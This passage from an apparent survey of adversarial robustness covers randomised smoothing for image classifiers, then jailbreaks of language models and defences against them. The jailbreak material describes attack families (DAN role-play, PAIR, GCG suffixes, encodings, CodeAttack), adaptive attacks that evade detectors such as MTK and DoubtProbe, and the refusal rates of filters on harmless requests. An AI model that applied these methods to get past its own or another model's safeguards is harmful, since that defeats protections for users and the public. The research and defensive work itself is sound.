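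### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the best attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label everywhere within the L2 radius

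R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier with that value of p, one whose decision boundary is a flat plane. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations from the plane. If an attacker moves the input 0.25 towards the plane, which is half a standard deviation, it is 0.78 standard deviations away and the correct label gets about 78% of the votes. A move of 0.64 reduces that share to one half.

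The defender can only estimate p. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the certified radius to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 1.23. Certifying every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, and at this noise level more than 27,000 copies would all have to agree.

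The certificate holds against any attack algorithm, but only within its radius, and most warping or snow changes an image by much more than that in L2 distance. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

Diffusion models have improved these results. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of more than 80% at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. These were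 among the highest certified accuracies published by 2024, and later methods may have exceeded them.

A radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet photograph, which usually enters the classifier as about 150,000 numbers. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each colour value by only a third of a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The L-infinity budget of 4/255 used in many ImageNet tests allows a total L2 change of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius.

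## Language models: listing jailbreaks or defending without a list

A certificate like the one from randomised smoothing needs a measure of distance between inputs, and no known measure suits jailbreaks, the main attacks on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

Jailbreaks fit the definition of an adversarial example fairly well. The attacker changes how a harmful request is presented, the request stays harmful, and the model wrongly complies. Unlike most attacks in image research, a jailbreak is targeted, because the attacker wants a particular harmful answer.

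### Why the perturbation set is hard to write down

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and can only replace it with another token. Even a narrow perturbation set is therefore huge and hard to search. For example, if an attacker may add 20 tokens to the end of a request from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions.

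That set would still leave out most jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) point out that attacks on language models mainly exploit meaning, grammar and context, while attacks on images often rely on changes too small to notice.

The number of characters changed in a request doesn't measure how much its meaning has changed. A request written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, looks nothing like the original but means the same. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake, which the model should answer even though the question is only a couple of words away from a dangerous one.

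Defenders therefore tend to list families of jailbreak instead of defining a set. Training on examples from a family brings in assumptions of its own:

| Family | Example | What training on the example may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised text | A search finds a string of tokens to add to the request | The string's position, its length and the search algorithm |
| Role-play | "DAN" prompts ask the model to play a character without rules | Wording and framing close to known prompts |
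| Automated rewriting | PAIR has a second model revise the request after each refusal | The second model's habits of phrasing |
| Encoding or translation | The request is in Base64 or Zulu | The encodings and languages on the list |
| Code-like structure | CodeAttack spreads the request through a program | The programming format |
| Long context | Many examples of compliance come before the request | The number and style of the examples |

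*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and every attack did badly against at least one model. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

Jailbreak evaluations report the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that get the model to attempt the harmful task. Under earlier papers' scoring methods, this rate could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the model generated, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. The counterpart of clean accuracy is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model or its filter refuses.

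### Training on optimised suffixes

The most direct attack-specific defence is to collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. Mazeika and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to train on a fixed set of harmful prompts, which had poor results. As with image models, old attacks target weights that training has since changed.

Their own method, R2D2, generates new attacks during training with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This algorithm uses gradients to shortlist token swaps in a suffix, tests a batch of them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a harmful answer. A single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improves them a little at a time:

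1. Pick eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each against the current model.
3. Update the model so that the harmful answers become less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The same update includes ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool.

The paper's training run had 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for eight attacks at each update would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. The run saved this time by building on attacks found for earlier weights, as "free" adversarial training does with perturbations.

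R2D2 worked very well against GCG, the attack it trained on. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness also improved against every other attack they tested, but less against those unlike GCG, including PAIR. They suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

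Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that their trained model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked "Could you please". It also answered a dangerous request when they phrased it politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse that phrasing.

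Common tests of usefulness did not detect this because they leave out the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. Without those markers, the model behaved as if it were not in a conversation and refused much less.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

R2D2 spends most of its computation searching through tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a defender can avoid this search by using PGD to perturb the tokens' embeddings, which can change gradually.

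For a prompt with tokens v₁ to vₙ and embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), Xhonneux and colleagues use the perturbation set

S(x) = { E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ : ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i }

They set ε between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. Ten gradient steps find the δ that makes a chosen harmful answer ŷ most likely, and training then minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

where y is a refusal. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. The other, CAPO, needs no such data because its loss discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

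R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack, while the embedding attack needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 uses 299 times as many passes as CAPO over a whole training run, which matches their totals of 166 million and 553,000. However, they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, and Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. With 500 updates and nothing else changed, R2D2 would still use about 75 times as many passes as CAPO.

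This perturbation set only shifts the embeddings of tokens already in the prompt, so it doesn't include added suffixes. Robustness to suffixes and rewordings therefore had to transfer from training on these shifts, and much of it did. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. CAPO did best on the small model Phi-3-mini, where GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves fluent prompts) failed every time. But after CAT, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

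These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that fails on all of them could still have a true success rate of about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value is what a correlation that strong would give with only four models.

The more convincing evidence is a control experiment, in which training Gemma the same way but without perturbing the embeddings made it no more robust. The refusal examples alone therefore don't explain the result. The new models also refused harmless requests much less often than models trained with R2D2, although they were still somewhat sensitive to blunt phrasing.

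### Anticipating harmful content instead of the attack's form

Embedding training requires a list of harmful requests and the answers to avoid, but no list of jailbreaks. Like several other defences, it relies on assumptions about the attacker's goal rather than the form of the attack.

Targeted latent adversarial training applies this idea to deeper layers. The original latent adversarial training searched for any perturbation of the representation that raised the loss. The targeted version searches for one that produces a specific harmful answer, then trains the model to resist that perturbation.

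Circuit breakers train the model so that the internal states that accompany harmful output no longer lead to it, while the states for harmless text stay much the same. This training doesn't search for perturbations. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes the method as rerouting harmful representations before they reach the output. The paper also cites a later test in which attacks on the embeddings succeeded every time against both released models. This matters most for models with public weights, because someone who can only type prompts can't set the embeddings directly.

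Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading developers combined filters with refusal training and red teaming, in which testers attack the model before release. Filtering was the most widely used defence in production.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained from a written policy that lists allowed and forbidden subjects. A language model generates the training examples from that policy, and the classifiers check both prompts and answers. Checking answers helps with unanticipated jailbreaks because the answer usually has to be readable, however strange the prompt was. Mazeika and colleagues note, however, that a jailbroken model can help the attacker by encoding its answer.

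The written policy defines forbidden content in advance, and the training data can also include expected forms of attack. Zhang and colleagues list Constitutional Classifiers among the defences that need jailbreaks in their training data, which would make them partly attack-specific. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups them with defences that learn from known attacks or policy violations. Neither team tested the classifiers.

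Yin and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of filters, which are also trained on a list of forbidden categories. Without a filter, attacks on the model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. Llama Guard 2 lowered this to 2.6% but blocked 59% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 lowered it to 8.8% and blocked 5.3% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked 83% of ordinary instructions, a rate so high that the test setup may be partly responsible.

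### Rapid response

A developer can also wait for a new jailbreak, collect a few examples, have a language model write many variations, and quickly retrain a filter on them. This approach, called rapid response, is attack-specific, but the developer makes assumptions about future attacks only after seeing the new jailbreak.

It is a version of the updating problem in which the defender sees only what attackers have submitted. The problem is probably easier for jailbreaks than for altered images, because a language model can reword a prompt without knowing how the attacker found it. The reworded prompts may still miss the feature that makes the jailbreak work. Yin and colleagues also warn that filters trained on known attacks can lag behind new ones, and that widening their coverage can make them refuse more harmless requests.

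### Detecting jailbreaks from internal states

Some detectors read the model's internal states instead of the text. Kadali and Papalexakis train one on labelled jailbreaks and harmless prompts to find patterns in each layer that separate the two. Their system then skips the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, it blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They expect that adding more kinds of attack would improve coverage, as one would expect of an attack-specific detector.

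Manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses no jailbreaks. It relies on a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones, and tracks which of them a new prompt resembles as it passes through the model:

1. At each layer, take the model's representation of the prompt's last token.
2. Rank all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it.
3. Record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts.
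4. Compare the resulting sequence of ranks, one per layer, with the sequences that harmless prompts produce, and flag the prompt if its own is unusual.

Suppose the method averaged the ranks of the two nearest harmless reference prompts instead of ten. If a prompt's five nearest reference prompts at some layer were harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmless, its value for that layer would be (3 + 5)/2 = 4. A typical harmless prompt would have harmless prompts in first and second place, for a value of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, so their average ranks fluctuate across layers.

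The tests covered ten kinds of jailbreak on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random jailbreak a higher score than a random harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The MTK detector's average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each model, and it had the best score of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 model-attack pairs.

A separate test included harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The table gives results for GCG jailbreaks.

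| Detector | What it examines | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Neighbours across all layers | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM | Responses to altered copies of the prompt | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| Gradient Cuff | Gradients related to refusal | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| SelfDefend | A second language model's opinion | 99% | 4% | 55% |

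A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts come from the same benchmark as the alarming-word test, which probably helps it on that test. Giving the other detectors similar examples reduced their false alarms, but most of these detectors also caught fewer jailbreaks.

The table's comparison with other detectors is less certain than it looks. Gradient Cuff catches 90% of GCG jailbreaks here, but its AUROC for the same attack on Llama 2 is only 0.57 in the main experiment. The two tests used different harmless prompts, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a gap.

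Overlap in the harmful prompts seems to matter less. The reference bank and the test jailbreaks both draw on a collection called AdvBench, although Zhang and colleagues say that the two come from different datasets. Averaged over three choices of harmless prompts, AUROC was about 0.885 when all the harmful reference prompts came from AdvBench and 0.884 when they came from a different collection.

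False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using MTK. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag 50,000 of them. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut that to 1,000, but MTK would then catch only 19% of GCG jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which modified GCG to evade each detector. They estimate that 17% of these attacks on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped MTK. For four other detectors, the figures ranged from 48% to 92%. They calculated these estimates by multiplying the jailbreak rate by the escape rate, which assumes the two are independent. If prompts that escape detection are also more likely to jailbreak the model, the true figures are higher.

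MTK's ranks have no usable gradient, so the attacks had to optimise a substitute. Athalye and colleagues found that defences without usable gradients often look stronger than they are. Zhang and colleagues accept that a better attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts in every layer. Derya and Sunar re-evaluated JBShield, another representation-level detector, and found it weaker under adaptive attack than its developers had first reported.

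### Checking whether a request survives rebuilding

MTK needs access to the model's internal states, but DoubtProbe, a system by Yin and colleagues, needs only the prompt. It assumes that many jailbreaks hide a harmful request by scattering or disguising its parts, and that another model will lose some of those parts when it summarises the request. DoubtProbe runs two checks in parallel.

In the structural check, a language model first breaks the prompt into labelled parts. A second call rebuilds the request from those parts alone. A third call compares the rebuilt request with the original and blocks the prompt if important content is missing. For example, if a prompt hides a request inside a programming exercise, the rebuilt version might mention only the exercise.

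In the semantic check, a language model judges whether the original prompt is unsafe. DoubtProbe blocks a prompt if it fails either check. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2.5-72B, with over-refusal in the last row.

| Test | No defence | Structural check only | Semantic check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN role-play | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
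| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Average over all attacks | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The structural check almost eliminates CodeAttack but does nearly nothing against role-play. A role-play prompt can state its request openly within a coherent story, so rebuilding leaves the request intact. DoubtProbe needs no list of jailbreaks, but its structural check still assumes that an attack conceals its content. The semantic check catches some attacks that don't, but a quarter of the DAN prompts still succeed.

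The result held up fairly well when Yin and colleagues switched to Llama-3.1-70B. Average attack success fell from 38.7% to 4.4%, although over-refusal rose to 4.6%.

The prompts in these tests were fixed in advance, but Yin and colleagues also used 100 harmful requests to test three attacks that could adjust to DoubtProbe's responses. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time, about twice its rate in the fixed test. A version of AutoDAN succeeded 22% of the time, and a method that mutates existing jailbreaks succeeded 4% of the time. Attackers who can keep trying can therefore do considerably better than the 3.3% average implies.

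DoubtProbe added about 5% to the response time in tests on five harmless and five harmful prompts. The delay is short because the checks run while the main model writes its answer, which the system holds back until the checks finish. However, every prompt requires four extra calls to a large language model.
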